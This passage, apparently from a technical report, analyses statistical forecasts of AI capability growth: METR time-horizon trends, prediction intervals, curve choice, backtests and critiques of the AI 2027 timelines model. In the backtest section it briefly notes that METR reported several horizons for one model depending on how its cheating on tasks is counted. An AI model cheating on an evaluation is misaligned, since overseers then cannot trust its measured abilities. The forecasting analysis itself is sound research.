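Their fuller model adds a random difficulty for each family and each task, as in item-response theory, and a correlation between repeated runs of the same system on the same task. The data clearly support including the correlation. If runs were independent and METR-style success curves were right, about 60% of the sets of runs would be all passes or all failures, but 83% are. After the first few attempts, further runs on the same task add very little information, and testing a model on more tasks reveals more about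 it. METR's bootstrap already reflects some of this because it resamples whole tasks and families.

To compare the models, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results in each group from the other four. They used four proper scoring rules: the logarithmic score, the Brier score, and two that directly test the 50% and 80% horizons. With three ways of weighting the tasks, this made 12 comparisons. Both of their models had better average scores than the single-slope logistic curve on all 12. The single-slope curve scored better than METR's standard version on 11.

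The improvement comes mainly from GPT-4-era systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, where the straight line fits worst. Some of the new estimates for these systems lie outside METR's original 95% intervals, which is direct evidence that the choice of curve can matter more than the sampling error those intervals measure. For most systems, however, the gain in score is too small to distinguish from chance. The old and new curves nearly coincide for the strongest systems, so the spline doesn't resolve the uncertainty about Opus 4.6 or its successors.

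Nguyen and Fithian also used their fuller model to estimate an ability score for each system, without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these scores match the logarithms of METR's horizons with an R² of 0.996, where 1 would be an exact match. METR's figures are therefore a good guide to how the systems rank in ability and how far apart they are, even where the conversion into minutes is wrong.

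The conversion also matters for tasks longer than any in the suite. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why new tasks of more than 30 hours should fall on the same straight line. The curve could flatten, as it does between 2 and 30 minutes, and then a small gain in ability would produce a huge jump in the horizon. It could also become steeper, which would make large gains in ability look like a slowdown.

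## Extrapolating the time-horizon trend

Forecasters often predict how capable AI will be next year by fitting a straight line to the logarithms of METR's time horizons and extending it. The capability distribution then describes a forecaster's belief about the horizon METR would measure for a leading model released on a given future date. Extending the line adds to the uncertainty of the individual measurements, because the effect of an error in the slope grows with every month of extrapolation.

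### The prediction formula

Let xᵢ be the release date of model i and yᵢ the base-2 logarithm of its horizon in minutes, so that one unit of y is one doubling. Suppose the models scatter around a true line with normal errors of constant but unknown variance σ². The least-squares estimate of the slope is

b = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / Sₓₓ, where Sₓₓ = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

The residual variance s² is the sum of the squared vertical distances from the line divided by n − 2, because the line has used up two parameters. For a model released on date x₀, the centre of the forecast is ŷ₀ = ȳ + b(x₀ − x̄), and the 95% prediction interval is

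ŷ₀ ± t · s · √(1 + 1/n + (x₀ − x̄)²/Sₓₓ)

where t is the 97.5th percentile of Student's t distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom. With the usual uninformative prior, this is also the central 95% of the predictive distribution.

The first two terms under the root also appear in a forecast without a trend. The 1 represents the scatter of the new model around the line, and the 1/n represents the error in the line's height at the average date. The last term represents the error in the slope, which has variance σ²/Sₓₓ. This error moves the forecast in proportion to the distance from x̄, so its contribution to the variance grows with the square of that distance. The contribution is smaller when the data cover a longer period, because Sₓₓ is larger. The plug-in forecast keeps only the 1 and replaces t with the normal value, 1.96.

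### Five models and the end of 2026

METR's table of January 2026 includes five models released in 2025.

| Model | Release date | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February | 60 min | 32–106 |
| o3 | 16 April | 121 min | 74–201 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 22 May | 101 min | 58–170 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August | 214 min | 117–480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November | 320 min | 170–729 |

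The fitted time horizon doubles every 118 days, and the models scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 0.31 doublings, or a factor of 1.24. Their average release date is 19 June 2025. The forecast date, 31 December 2026, is 560 days later, three and a half times as far from the average as the most distant data point. The three terms under the root are 1 for the scatter of individual models, 0.2 for uncertainty in the mean, and 6.9 for uncertainty in the slope, given that Sₓₓ is 45,470 square days. Uncertainty in the slope therefore accounts for 85% of the forecast variance.

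The forecast is centred on 62 hours. To see how much each unknown matters, we can add them one at a time and calculate the chance that the horizon exceeds 167 hours, about a month of full-time work.

| What the forecast allows for | 95% range | Chance of more than 167 h |
|---|---|---|
| Scatter of the new model only (plug-in) | 41–94 h | 0.00017% |
| Also an unknown height | 39–98 h | 0.0011% |
| Also an unknown slope | 19–204 h | 5.1% |
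| Also an unknown variance | 9–430 h | 10% |

The plug-in forecast gives a month-long horizon (167 hours) a probability of two in a million, while the predictive distribution gives it one in ten. Almost all of the difference comes from uncertainty about the slope. The unknown variance made most of the difference in the earlier example with six observations and no trend, but here it only doubles the probability. Once uncertainty about the slope is included, 167 hours is just 1.6 units of scale above the centre, where the normal and t curves are still fairly close. Further out, the unknown variance again makes most of the difference. For a horizon above 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work, the normal curve gives a probability of about five in a billion and the t distribution gives 0.5%.

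### What the five points leave out

The calculation treats each horizon as if METR had measured it exactly. METR's intervals imply standard errors of 0.37 to 0.54 doublings, all larger than the scatter of the points around the line. The scatter is probably smaller because an unlucky choice of tasks shifts all five horizons together, which does not affect the residuals. A shared error with a standard deviation of 0.4 doublings would widen the forecast range to roughly 7–520 hours. The wider range applies to forecasts of the horizon on similar tasks in general, but not to forecasts of METR's next result on the same suite.

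Errors in the human completion times are also largely shared across models. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty about those times through to the horizons and the trend. The models' confidence intervals became 14% wider, and counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, which would put the centre of our forecast at 27 or 142 hours instead of 62. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, because multiplying all the horizons by the same number doesn't affect it. An error that grows with task length would affect it. For example, if METR hired stronger professionals for the harder tasks, the long tasks would look too short. ErnestScribbler had no data to test for this.

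Replacing the tasks can change the scatter as well as the level. METR had measured the same five models on its previous suite, where their horizons were 56, 94, 86, 138 and 289 minutes. A line through those values has almost the same slope, with a doubling time of 122 days, but the residual standard deviation s is 0.20 instead of 0.31. The forecast becomes 45 hours with a range of 13–155, and the chance of exceeding 167 hours falls from 10% to 2%. With only three degrees of freedom, s is a very noisy estimate. The t distribution allows for that noise on average, but a forecaster can't use it to detect whether the scatter in a particular sample is too low.

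The models aren't independent draws either, since Anthropic made three of them and OpenAI made the other two. The effective number of observations is therefore probably below five, and the interval should be wider.

The forecast also depends on which models are included. Claude Opus 4 scored below o3, which was already available, so a forecaster interested only in record-setting models would leave it out. Doing so barely changes the central estimate, from 62 to 60 hours, but widens the 95% range to 3.5–1,050 hours. Most of the widening occurs because the fit loses one degree of freedom, which raises the critical t-value from 3.18 to 4.30.

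### A forecast from many benchmarks

The obvious remedy is to use more models over a longer period. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) combines 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve in the difference between the model's capability, C, and the benchmark's difficulty. Although the fit uses no release dates, the capability of the best models rises roughly linearly, by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45–0.67).

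To express this in time horizons, Ho and colleagues fitted a second line between C and the logarithm of METR's figures:

horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 C − 4.58)

The time horizon grows by a factor of 7.6 per year, doubling about every four months. The extrapolation gives a horizon of 17 weeks by October 2028, with a 95% interval of 2.6–30 weeks. These appear to be calendar weeks of 168 hours rather than working weeks of 40 hours. At the projected score of 4.4, the formula gives about 1,900 hours, which is 11 calendar weeks or 48 working weeks.

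Our five-model line happens to give nearly the same central estimate, 16 such weeks on 1 October 2028, but its 95% range runs from about 0.3 to 780 weeks. Much of the difference in width is justified, because Ho and colleagues estimated the slope from many more models over a longer period.

If we apply the ends of the forecast's own slope interval for three years, the horizon falls by a factor of 3.0 or rises by a factor of 3.8, giving a range of roughly 6–64 weeks. The published upper limit of 30 weeks is less than half of 64, even before we allow for errors in the conversion from scores to horizons. That conversion explains 85% of the variation in log horizons, and the forecast applies it to a score of 4.4, although the best model in the data, GPT-5, scored only 2.65. A forecaster concerned about very capable systems would need a higher upper limit.

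### The choice of window

A longer series makes the estimate of the slope more precise only if the slope has stayed the same. METR's January table gives a doubling time for each of three starting dates. The table below uses each doubling time to extrapolate from Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon of 320 minutes to 31 December 2026.

| Models released | Doubling time | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
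| Since 2019 | 196 days | 22 h |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 45 h |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 124 h |

The forecasts differ by a factor of almost six. METR gives a 95% interval of 107–161 days for the middle doubling time, which excludes both of the others. That interval describes how much the estimate might change with a new set of tasks, but not with a different start date for the trend. The 95% interval from our five models is 76–257 days, which contains all three doubling times. It is wider because the models cover only nine months.

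With METR's larger task suite, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, mainly because the new tasks lowered the measured horizons of GPT-4 models by 35–57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. Dror Poleg's dashboard, which uses a later METR results file with 26 models, gives a doubling time of 188 days for the whole period and 129 days since 2023.

There are reasons to distrust each window. The long one includes GPT-2, which has little in common with current systems. The shorter ones start with models whose horizons were only minutes long, and according to Nguyen and Fithian, tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so some of the rapid growth may come from the time scale rather than from greater ability. METR's first estimate of the post-2024 trend also rested on only six data points, according to *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January update. Its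 author expects growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts, makes up a large share of spending on compute.

Other data partly support both sides. In *BRIDGE*, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) inferred task difficulty from which models solved each task, and used METR's tasks to convert difficulty into human time. Taking the best model in each two-month period, they found a doubling time of about six months, close to the one for METR's longest window. But Ho and colleagues found a break in their series in April 2024, after which progress was 1.95 times as fast.

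Forecasters who look for such a break can easily find one by chance. When Ho and colleagues ran their detection method on artificial data with no acceleration, it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average. A forecaster who picks the best-fitting break and then treats its date as if it had been known in advance will compute too narrow an interval.

In November 2026, METR published a study of progress at Anthropic. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic's own benchmark index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5–2.8. METR warned that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the ratio.

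This result also depends on which models are included. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone are consistent with one jump at Claude Mythos and an otherwise steady pace. The data no longer fit that pattern when Anthropic's unreleased models are included.

If growth in METR's time horizons had sped up by the same factor of 1.9, the doubling time would have fallen from 118 days to 62. Starting from 320 minutes in November 2025, the horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 480 hours, slightly above the upper limit of our t-based range, which accounts for uncertainty about the growth rate but not for changes in it.

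### When the trend reaches a month

Forecasters often want a date instead of a horizon. If L is the logarithm of the threshold, the fitted line reaches it on

x* = x̄ + (L − ȳ)/b

The remaining time is inversely proportional to the slope b, so doubling b halves the time and halving b doubles it. Symmetric uncertainty about b therefore produces a distribution of dates with a long late tail.

The five-model line reaches 167 hours in mid-June 2027. There is a 2.5% chance that the true line reaches it before October 2026, and a 2.5% chance that it has not reached it by late October 2029. This range extends about eight and a half months before the central date and 28 months after it. For 2,000 hours, the central date is August 2028 and the range runs from July 2027 to May 2032, or 13 months before and 45 months after.

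The posterior also gives a 0.5% chance that the true slope is zero or negative, in which case the line never reaches the threshold. Even without those cases, the average crossing date is infinite, because slopes just above zero put the crossing arbitrarily far in the future. A forecaster should report the median and other percentiles, since an average date from a simulation would depend on where the simulation stops.

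Slower growth in computing power is one concrete reason why the slope might fall. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, start from a model in which a system's horizon depends on the compute used to train it, multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. The algorithms improve as developers spend compute on experiments, though new ideas may become harder to find. Horizons and compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, and given the model this implies that

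growth rate of horizon = c × growth rate of research compute

for some constant c. If compute grows half as fast, so does the logarithm of the horizon.

Whitfill and colleagues then used OpenAI's projection of its own spending, in which compute grows close to its past trend until about 2028 and more slowly after that. Under this projection, a one-month 50% horizon would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and a one-month 80% horizon would arrive seven years later than it otherwise would. Later milestones are delayed longer because more of the growth they need falls in the slow period.

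As a check, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose members share the same algorithms. The logarithm of the horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute, and a single slope for all the comparisons explained 91% of the variation within them. The trend flattened somewhat for the largest models, and allowing for this raised the estimated delay in reaching a one-week horizon from two years to seven. They call the evidence consistent with their theory but not decisive.

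The main dispute is over the model's assumption that compute limits algorithmic progress and research labour doesn't. This rules out AI systems speeding up their own development without more hardware. Adding human researchers to the model changes the result only slightly, since halving compute growth would then slow the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. Adding AI researchers could change it much more.

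METR's Anthropic study is evidence against the assumption. Infobae reports that METR was confident that faster growth in compute had not caused the acceleration, and attributed about 80% of it to the use of AI in research. But METR called the 80% estimate very uncertain, and outsiders cannot check it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most useful. A forecaster who takes both possibilities seriously should lengthen the late tail of the forecast to allow for a compute slowdown, and the early tail to allow for faster AI-assisted research.

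### Four curves with the same past

The forecasts so far have assumed that the logarithm of the horizon follows a straight line. Jonas Moss, whose estimates of task difficulty appeared in the previous section, also tried four shapes for the growth of ability over time: a straight line (which means exponential growth in horizons), a quadratic, a power law and a curve that levels off. He fitted each to METR's Time Horizon 1.1 results, with GPT-5.2 as the latest model, using the same model of task difficulty.

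The curves fitted almost equally well, with Brier scores of about 0.067. Moss also estimated how well each curve would predict results left out of the fit, and the four summed logarithmic scores differed by at most about 6. But their forecasts diverged. The saturating curve almost never reached a one-month horizon, while the other three eventually pass any threshold.

A gap of 6 in a logarithmic score is effectively a tie here, even though naive weighting would favour the better curve by e⁶, or about 400 to 1. The total comes from thousands of task results, many of them correlated, so a small misfit elsewhere in the model can easily create a gap this large. Thomas Kwa of METR suggested that models from before 2023, back to GPT-2, would count against some of the curves. When Moss added them, the largest gap fell to about 3, or 20 to 1. Because the weights change so much when older models are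 included, they are a poor basis for forecasting how new models will perform.

METR prefers an exponential trend because, according to its tracker, it fitted the time horizons of models from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a linear trend or a hyperbolic one, which goes to infinity at a finite date. METR rejects a logistic curve because it has seen no sign of a slowdown, and because tiny differences in the early data would imply very different ceilings. The second reason is correct, but a ceiling could exist even if the early data can't be used to estimate it reliably. The early part of a logistic curve also looks exponential, so a forecaster would see no slowdown yet under either trend. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits a sigmoid, another S-shaped curve, to METR's original data and concludes that a plateau is plausible.

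We can learn almost nothing about curvature from a series as short as our five models. If we add a quadratic term to the line, the residual standard deviation is 0.33 doublings instead of 0.31, so the fit is about the same once we account for the extra parameter. But the centre of the forecast for the end of 2026 falls from 62 hours to 3.6 hours, because the five points happen to bend slightly downwards, and the 95% range extends by a factor of ten million in each direction. A forecaster who leaves the curvature completely free therefore gets no usable forecast.

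### Averaging over curves

The standard way to handle this model uncertainty is to average the forecasts from several curves. If Mₖ is the k-th curve, the chance that the horizon H exceeds a threshold h is

P(H > h | data) = Σ wₖ P(H > h | data, Mₖ)

The weight wₖ is proportional to the curve's prior probability times the probability of the data under that curve. Each term in the sum should account for uncertainty about that curve's parameters. If the data are equally probable under every curve, the weights equal the prior probabilities.

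This matters a great deal in the tail, where one curve can supply nearly all of the probability, though it may not matter much near the centre. Here is the result of averaging the straight line and the quadratic from the five-model example.

| Weight on the quadratic | More than 167 h | More than 2,000 h |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 11% | 1.6% |
| 50% | 15% | 6% |
| 100% | 21% | 12% |

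Giving the quadratic a weight of 10% barely changes the chance of a month-long horizon but triples the chance of a year-long one. The year-long probability depends mostly on this weight, which the five data points can't determine. The 12% isn't a credible forecast, because it comes from a curve whose curvature is almost unconstrained. A forecaster could instead use a curve with limited curvature, such as one in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, but would then have to choose the limit. Anyone reporting a tail probability needs to state this choice, as with the prior on the variance.

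Moss considered a forecaster who believes that growth is faster than exponential, gives the quadratic and the power law equal weight, and wants to know when the 80% horizon will reach 125 years. The average date is about April 2031 if the horizon refers to a random task, and about June 2030 if it refers to a task of typical difficulty. These dates are less than a year apart, even though the two definitions gave horizons more than an order of magnitude apart for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On a steep curve, a large error in the estimated horizon changes the forecast date only slightly. A forecaster who put most of the weight on the saturating curve would not expect a 125-year horizon.

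### How extrapolations have fared

The backtests that forecasters published in 2025 and 2026 mostly test the centre of a forecast. Ho and colleagues refitted their line using only models released before September 2024, and the line was slightly too low for the following year. Every model that set a new record in that period was a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. Ho and colleagues chose that start date because it would be the hardest for their method, so the small error is encouraging, but a single test is weak evidence about whether 95% intervals contain 95% of outcomes.

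A live forecast did worse. In January 2026, a forecaster who has since joined METR predicted the best 50% horizon at the end of the year, with a median of 24 hours and 20th and 80th percentiles of about 15 and 40. In February, with ten months still to go, METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. The forecaster's follow-up post, *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence), calls the forecast much too low and gives a new guess of more than 100 hours.

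The corresponding 20th to 80th percentile range from our five models is 34–112 hours. On a logarithmic scale, it is only slightly wider than the range in Planned Obsolescence. The two differ mainly in their centres, because Planned Obsolescence started from the trend since 2019, which implied a little under 20 hours, and raised the estimate to 24 in case growth had sped up. A wider interval around the same centre would have helped, but most of the disagreement came from the choice of which years to fit the trend to.

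We can also check the five-model line against later models. For early February 2026, it predicts a time horizon of 9 hours, with a plug-in range of 6–14 hours and a t-based range of 3–25. Both ranges contain Opus 4.6's time horizon of 12 hours. For the end of June, it predicts 21 hours, with a plug-in range of 14–32 and a t-based range of 5–86. METR gives three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, one for each way of counting its cheating. The t-based range contains two of them (11.3 and 71 hours), and the plug-in range contains none.

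The forecast of 62 hours for the end of 2026 cannot be tested cleanly, because METR's old suite is unreliable above 16 hours. METR's new suite has longer tasks, but they also differ from the old ones, and the January revision showed that changing the tasks can change the measured trend.

Extrapolations can also go wrong when people apply them to work unlike METR's tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares such extrapolations with data from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in the companies' real work. He finds that the projections greatly overestimate the length of research task that AI can complete. At 80% success, OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than an extension of METR's trend predicts. Naam attributes the gap partly to benchmarks that favour tasks a computer can mark as right or wrong. The prediction formula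 can't correct for this, because the terms under the root describe only scatter and estimation error on METR's own tasks.

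## The AI 2027 timelines model and its successor

To predict the date of a milestone from a trend in time horizons, a forecaster must also know how long a horizon the milestone requires, whether growth will speed up, and how much AI will accelerate its own development. Nobody has measured these, so the AI 2027 timelines model gives most of them a probability distribution, based largely on its developers' judgment. The model accompanied *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from April 2025 in which AI systems take over AI research within about two years.

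Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, predicted when the leading AI company would first have a superhuman coder. The company could use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many copies of this system as it has research engineers, and each copy would do coding tasks 30 times as fast as the best engineer. The capability distribution here is a forecaster's belief about when one future system will arrive.

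### How the simulation works

The program draws one value for each uncertain parameter and calculates when a superhuman coder would arrive given those values. It repeats this thousands of times, and the forecast probability of a superhuman coder by a given date is the share of runs in which one arrives by then. The result is a predictive distribution whose weights come mostly from judgment rather than data.

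Most of the distributions are lognormal. The forecaster states an 80% range from a to b, and this fixes both the median and the standard deviation of the logarithm:

median = √(ab)

σ = ln(b/a) / 2.56

The simpler of the model's two versions extends METR's trend in the 80% time horizon. Task lengths are in working time, so a year is 2,000 hours.

| Parameter | Median | 80% range |
|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon in March 2025 | 15 minutes | none |
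| Required horizon (Lifland) | 10 years | 1 month–1,200 years |
| Required horizon (Jurkovic) | 1.5 months | 16 hours–2 years |
| Doubling time | 4.5 months | 2.5–9 months |
| Extra time to become fast and cheap enough | 4 months | 0.5–30 months |
| Lead of internal models over public ones | 1.2 months | 0.25–6 months |
| Speed-up of algorithmic progress from a superhuman coder (Lifland) | 8.5 times | 2.5–40 times |

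The doubling time is a compromise between METR's original estimates of a doubling every 7 months since 2019 and every 3.5 months since 2024. Lifland thought a six-month horizon on real work would be enough, but he raised the requirement to ten years on METR's tasks because they come with clearer feedback than real work and METR's human testers were not the best experts.

The program also samples the shape of the trend. Lifland gave a 45% chance to a constant doubling time, 45% to one that shrinks by 10% with each doubling, and 10% to one that grows by 10%. Jurkovic's figures were 50%, 40% and 10%. Once the horizon reaches the required length, the program adds the extra time for speed and cost and subtracts the lead of internal models. It also shortens the total time to account for AI helping researchers along the way.

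Lifland's median was August 2027, with an 80% range from October 2025 to 2039. Jurkovic's was also 2027, with a range of 2025 to 2033. Both gave later overall forecasts to allow for factors outside their models, with medians of 2030 for Lifland and 2028 for Jurkovic.

Choosing a lognormal this way assumes that its width is known. If a forecaster keeps 2.5 and 9 months as the 10th and 90th percentiles of the doubling time, but replaces the normal curve on the log scale with a t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, the chance of a doubling time under one month rises from 0.09% to 1.4%. Lifland saw a similar problem with the required horizon and would have preferred a fatter right tail than the lognormal's. He thought a fatter tail would make little difference, because he expected horizons to be growing faster than exponentially once they reached years.

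### A curve that reaches infinity

In mid-2025 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of the model. One of the main targets was the accelerating curve. Let T be the first doubling time and α the fraction by which each doubling is shorter than the last. The time needed for n doublings is a geometric series:

t = T [1 + (1 − α) + … + (1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] = T [1 − (1 − α)ⁿ] / α

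As n grows, (1 − α)ⁿ shrinks to zero and t approaches T/α. With T = 4.5 months and α = 0.1, infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months. Solving for n gives the horizon at time t:

H(t) = H₀ (1 − αt/T)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − α))

The exponent is about −6.6 when α = 0.1, so the horizon becomes infinite at 45 months, or December 2028 counting from March 2025. The starting horizon, H₀, only multiplies the curve, so it doesn't affect that date.

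The required horizon also has surprisingly little effect on the arrival date. This table gives the months needed to get from a 15-minute horizon to each of three required horizons, before any speed-up from AI assistance. The main figures are for a first doubling time of 4.5 months, and those in brackets are for 2.5 and 9 months.

| Required horizon | Doublings | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
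|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 9.4 | 42 (23–84) | 28 (16–57) |
| 10 years | 16.3 | 73 (41–147) | 37 (21–74) |
| 1,200 years | 23.2 | 104 (58–209) | 41 (23–82) |

Raising the required task length from a month to 1,200 years adds 62 months to the forecast on the exponential trend but only 13 on the accelerating one. Lifland's very wide range for this requirement therefore has little effect in the 45% of his runs that use the accelerating trend. The starting value also has little effect on that trend. If AI systems in March 2025 had managed only 15-nanosecond tasks, the accelerating curve would have reached ten-year tasks only eight months later than it otherwise would. When a Reddit user put that absurd starting value into the full simulation, the median moved to 2035 because the exponential runs took much longer, but the most likely date was still 2026.

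The arrival date in the accelerating runs depends mainly on T/α, but the original model varied only T. Its 80% range for T puts the infinite horizon between 25 and 90 months away. If the model had also varied α, using a lognormal distribution with an 80% range of 5–20%, the infinite horizon would have been roughly 18–120 months away. Peter Johnson, another critic of the model, argued that the accelerating runs largely determine every percentile from the 5th to the 50th.

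Titotal also criticised the model for fixing the starting horizon at 15 minutes, but leaving out uncertainty here was a much smaller omission. Lifland's uncertainty about the required horizon has a standard deviation of 5.4 doublings. Adding an independent error of a factor of 2 in the starting horizon would raise this only to 5.5.

titotal also fitted two accelerating curves to METR's data, each with three free parameters. They fitted about equally well, but one reached infinity by 2030 while the other had reached a horizon of only a few months. As with Jonas Moss's four curves, the data cannot tell the forecaster which shape to use.

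Even the runs with a constant doubling time grew faster than exponentially, because the program sped them up to allow for AI assistance. When titotal ran this speedup backwards, it implied that AI progress in 2025 was already 66% faster than in 2022. Jurkovic himself estimated that AI tools had made algorithmic progress only 3–30% faster.

A bug that Lifland and Jurkovic disclosed in December 2025 probably explains much of this mismatch. They intended m − 1 to grow exponentially, where m is the factor by which AI multiplies the speed of research, but the program made m itself grow exponentially. For a multiplier that rises from 1.1 to 8.5, the halfway value was 3.06 instead of 1.87. Going back in time, the intended formula approaches 1, meaning no help from AI, while the faulty one approaches 0. The bug made the median about nine months too early.

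### Lifland's reply and the revised model

Lifland replied for himself and his *AI 2027* co-author Daniel Kokotajlo. He accepted several of titotal's corrections and awarded a $500 bounty for them. He also dropped one argument for acceleration, that companies had been releasing their models sooner after training them. As titotal had pointed out, shorter delays would make the recent trend look faster than it was.

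He agreed that the choice of accelerating curve was fairly arbitrary but still thought acceleration was plausible. He argued that going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks is probably easier than going from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks. A forecaster who accepted the rest of the model should give a superhuman coder more than a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, even if they were very confident that horizons would not accelerate in this way.

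titotal and Lifland disagreed more fundamentally about whether to model things for which there are no data. titotal wanted each component to have either a strong theoretical justification or a good fit to past data. Lifland thought no timelines model could meet that standard and still include all the important factors. He has a point, because leaving acceleration out means setting α to exactly zero, which is also a guess. But a parameter with this much influence needs its own distribution, and the original model gave it a single value.

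Lifland had already revised the model by then, in May 2025, and credits Johnson with suggesting or inspiring all of the changes. The largest change, allowing for diminishing returns to research, made the simpler version's median 13 months later. The revised model also lets acceleration begin partway through a run, with a probability that rises as horizons get longer, which added 5 months. Giving α a distribution added only 1 month.

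Together, the revisions moved the median by only 18 months, to February 2029, but they moved the 90th percentile by 13 years, from 2039 to 2052. Lifland listed each revision's effect only on the median, so readers cannot tell which revisions lengthened the late tail. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, calls for independent testing and open sensitivity analyses of influential forecasting models. A sensitivity analysis of a model like this one should report the 10th and 90th percentiles as well as the median.

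### Adding up correlated gaps

Lifland put more weight on the model's second version, which starts from the date when AI systems match the best human experts on the research problems in RE-Bench. It then adds the time needed to cross seven gaps between that benchmark and real work. These are his estimates in months, assuming progress at the 2024 pace.

| Gap | Median | 80% range |
|---|---|---|
| Handling longer tasks | 18 | 2–144 |
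| Working with large codebases | 3 | 0.5–18 |
| Working without outside feedback | 6 | 0.8–45 |
| Managing several connected projects | 1.4 | 0.5–4 |
| Learning a company's specialised work | 1.7 | 0.5–6 |
| Becoming fast and cheap enough | 6.9 | 1–48 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 1–30 |

If one gap is easy to close, the others probably are too, so the program correlates their sizes. It draws a set of normal variables with a correlation of 0.7, then converts each one to the value at the same percentile of its gap's distribution.

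The correlation has a large effect on the total. Here are approximate results for the last six gaps, which are all lognormal.

| Correlation | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17 months | 46 months | 130 months |
| 0.7 | 6 months | 30 months | 150 months |
| 1 | 4 months | 25 months | 150 months |

An early date requires all six gaps to be short, because one long gap delays the whole project. When they are independent, at least one is likely to be long. The chance that all six fall within the fastest 10% of their ranges is one in a million if the gaps are independent, but 1.4% with a correlation of 0.7. Correlation therefore cuts the 10th percentile by almost two thirds and the median by a third, while the 90th percentile rises only slightly.

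Ignoring the correlation would make the range too narrow and the median too late. But the 0.7 is a guess, and Lifland and Jurkovic did not model any uncertainty about it.

With Lifland's estimates, the original version of this model gave a median of December 2028 and an 80% range from December 2025 to beyond 2050. Forecasters at FutureSearch used the same model with their own estimates and got a median of 2032.

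### Lognormal or inverse Gaussian?

The first gap in the table depends on how long time horizons will take to double when AI systems match the best experts on RE-Bench. Lifland and Jurkovic gave this doubling time a lognormal distribution with an 80% range of 0.5 to 18 months. A commenter on an online forum objected that the early dates result from the extreme width of this distribution rather than from any evidence of rapid growth.

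Comparison with the present doubling time supports part of this objection. The distribution for the present doubling time runs from 2.5 to 9 months, with a median of 4.7 and a mean of 5.4. For the later doubling time, the median falls to 3.0 months, which implies faster growth, but the mean rises to 8.0, which implies slower growth. The 10th percentile falls from 2.5 months to 0.5, mostly because the later distribution is wider.

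The commenter proposed an inverse Gaussian distribution instead. This describes how long a quantity takes to reach a fixed level if it grows at a steady average rate with random fluctuations, so it is a natural choice for doubling times. To compare the two distributions, we can give them the same mean and variance. An inverse Gaussian with mean μ and shape parameter λ has variance μ³/λ, and a lognormal with mean μ has variance μ²(exp(σ²) − 1). Setting these equal gives

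λ = μ / (exp(σ²) − 1)

With σ = 1.40 and μ = 7.97 months, λ is 1.32. The 10th and 90th percentiles of the matched inverse Gaussian are 0.44 and 18.7 months, close to the original 0.5 and 18, but the distributions differ in other respects.

| Doubling time below | Lognormal | Inverse Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 50% | 59% |
| 1 month | 22% | 29% |
| 0.5 months | 10% | 12% |
| 0.25 months | 3.8% | 2.6% |
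| 0.1 months | 0.75% | 0.034% |

The commenter was right that the lognormal has a much fatter tail at extremely fast rates. The probability of a doubling time under three days (a tenth of a month) is 22 times as high under the lognormal as under the inverse Gaussian. But the curves cross at about eleven days, and the inverse Gaussian gives the higher probability for every threshold from there to three months. Its median doubling time is only 2.1 months, so replacing the lognormal with it would make a typical run faster.

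The extreme tail has little effect on the arrival date. In a typical run the horizon has to double only about five times, from 2.7 hours to 89. That takes about two weeks at three days per doubling, and less than two months at eleven days per doubling. Both durations are short compared with the other gaps.

The width of the distribution affects the forecast much more than the choice between the lognormal and the inverse Gaussian. If we keep the mean at 8.0 months but give the lognormal the narrower σ of the present doubling time, its median rises from 3 months to 7, and the forecast becomes much later. The commenter argued for a narrower distribution, partly because the matched inverse Gaussian is too spread out to describe a credible growth process. But that reasoning applies to random fluctuations in growth. Lifland and Jurkovic's range also includes their uncertainty about the average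 growth rate, and that uncertainty could reasonably be wider. Evidence that past estimates of future doubling times have missed by similar factors would be a better defence of the range.

### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced both versions with a new model, described in *AI Futures Model* (2025). The new model measures progress in effective compute, which is the computing power used for training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms.

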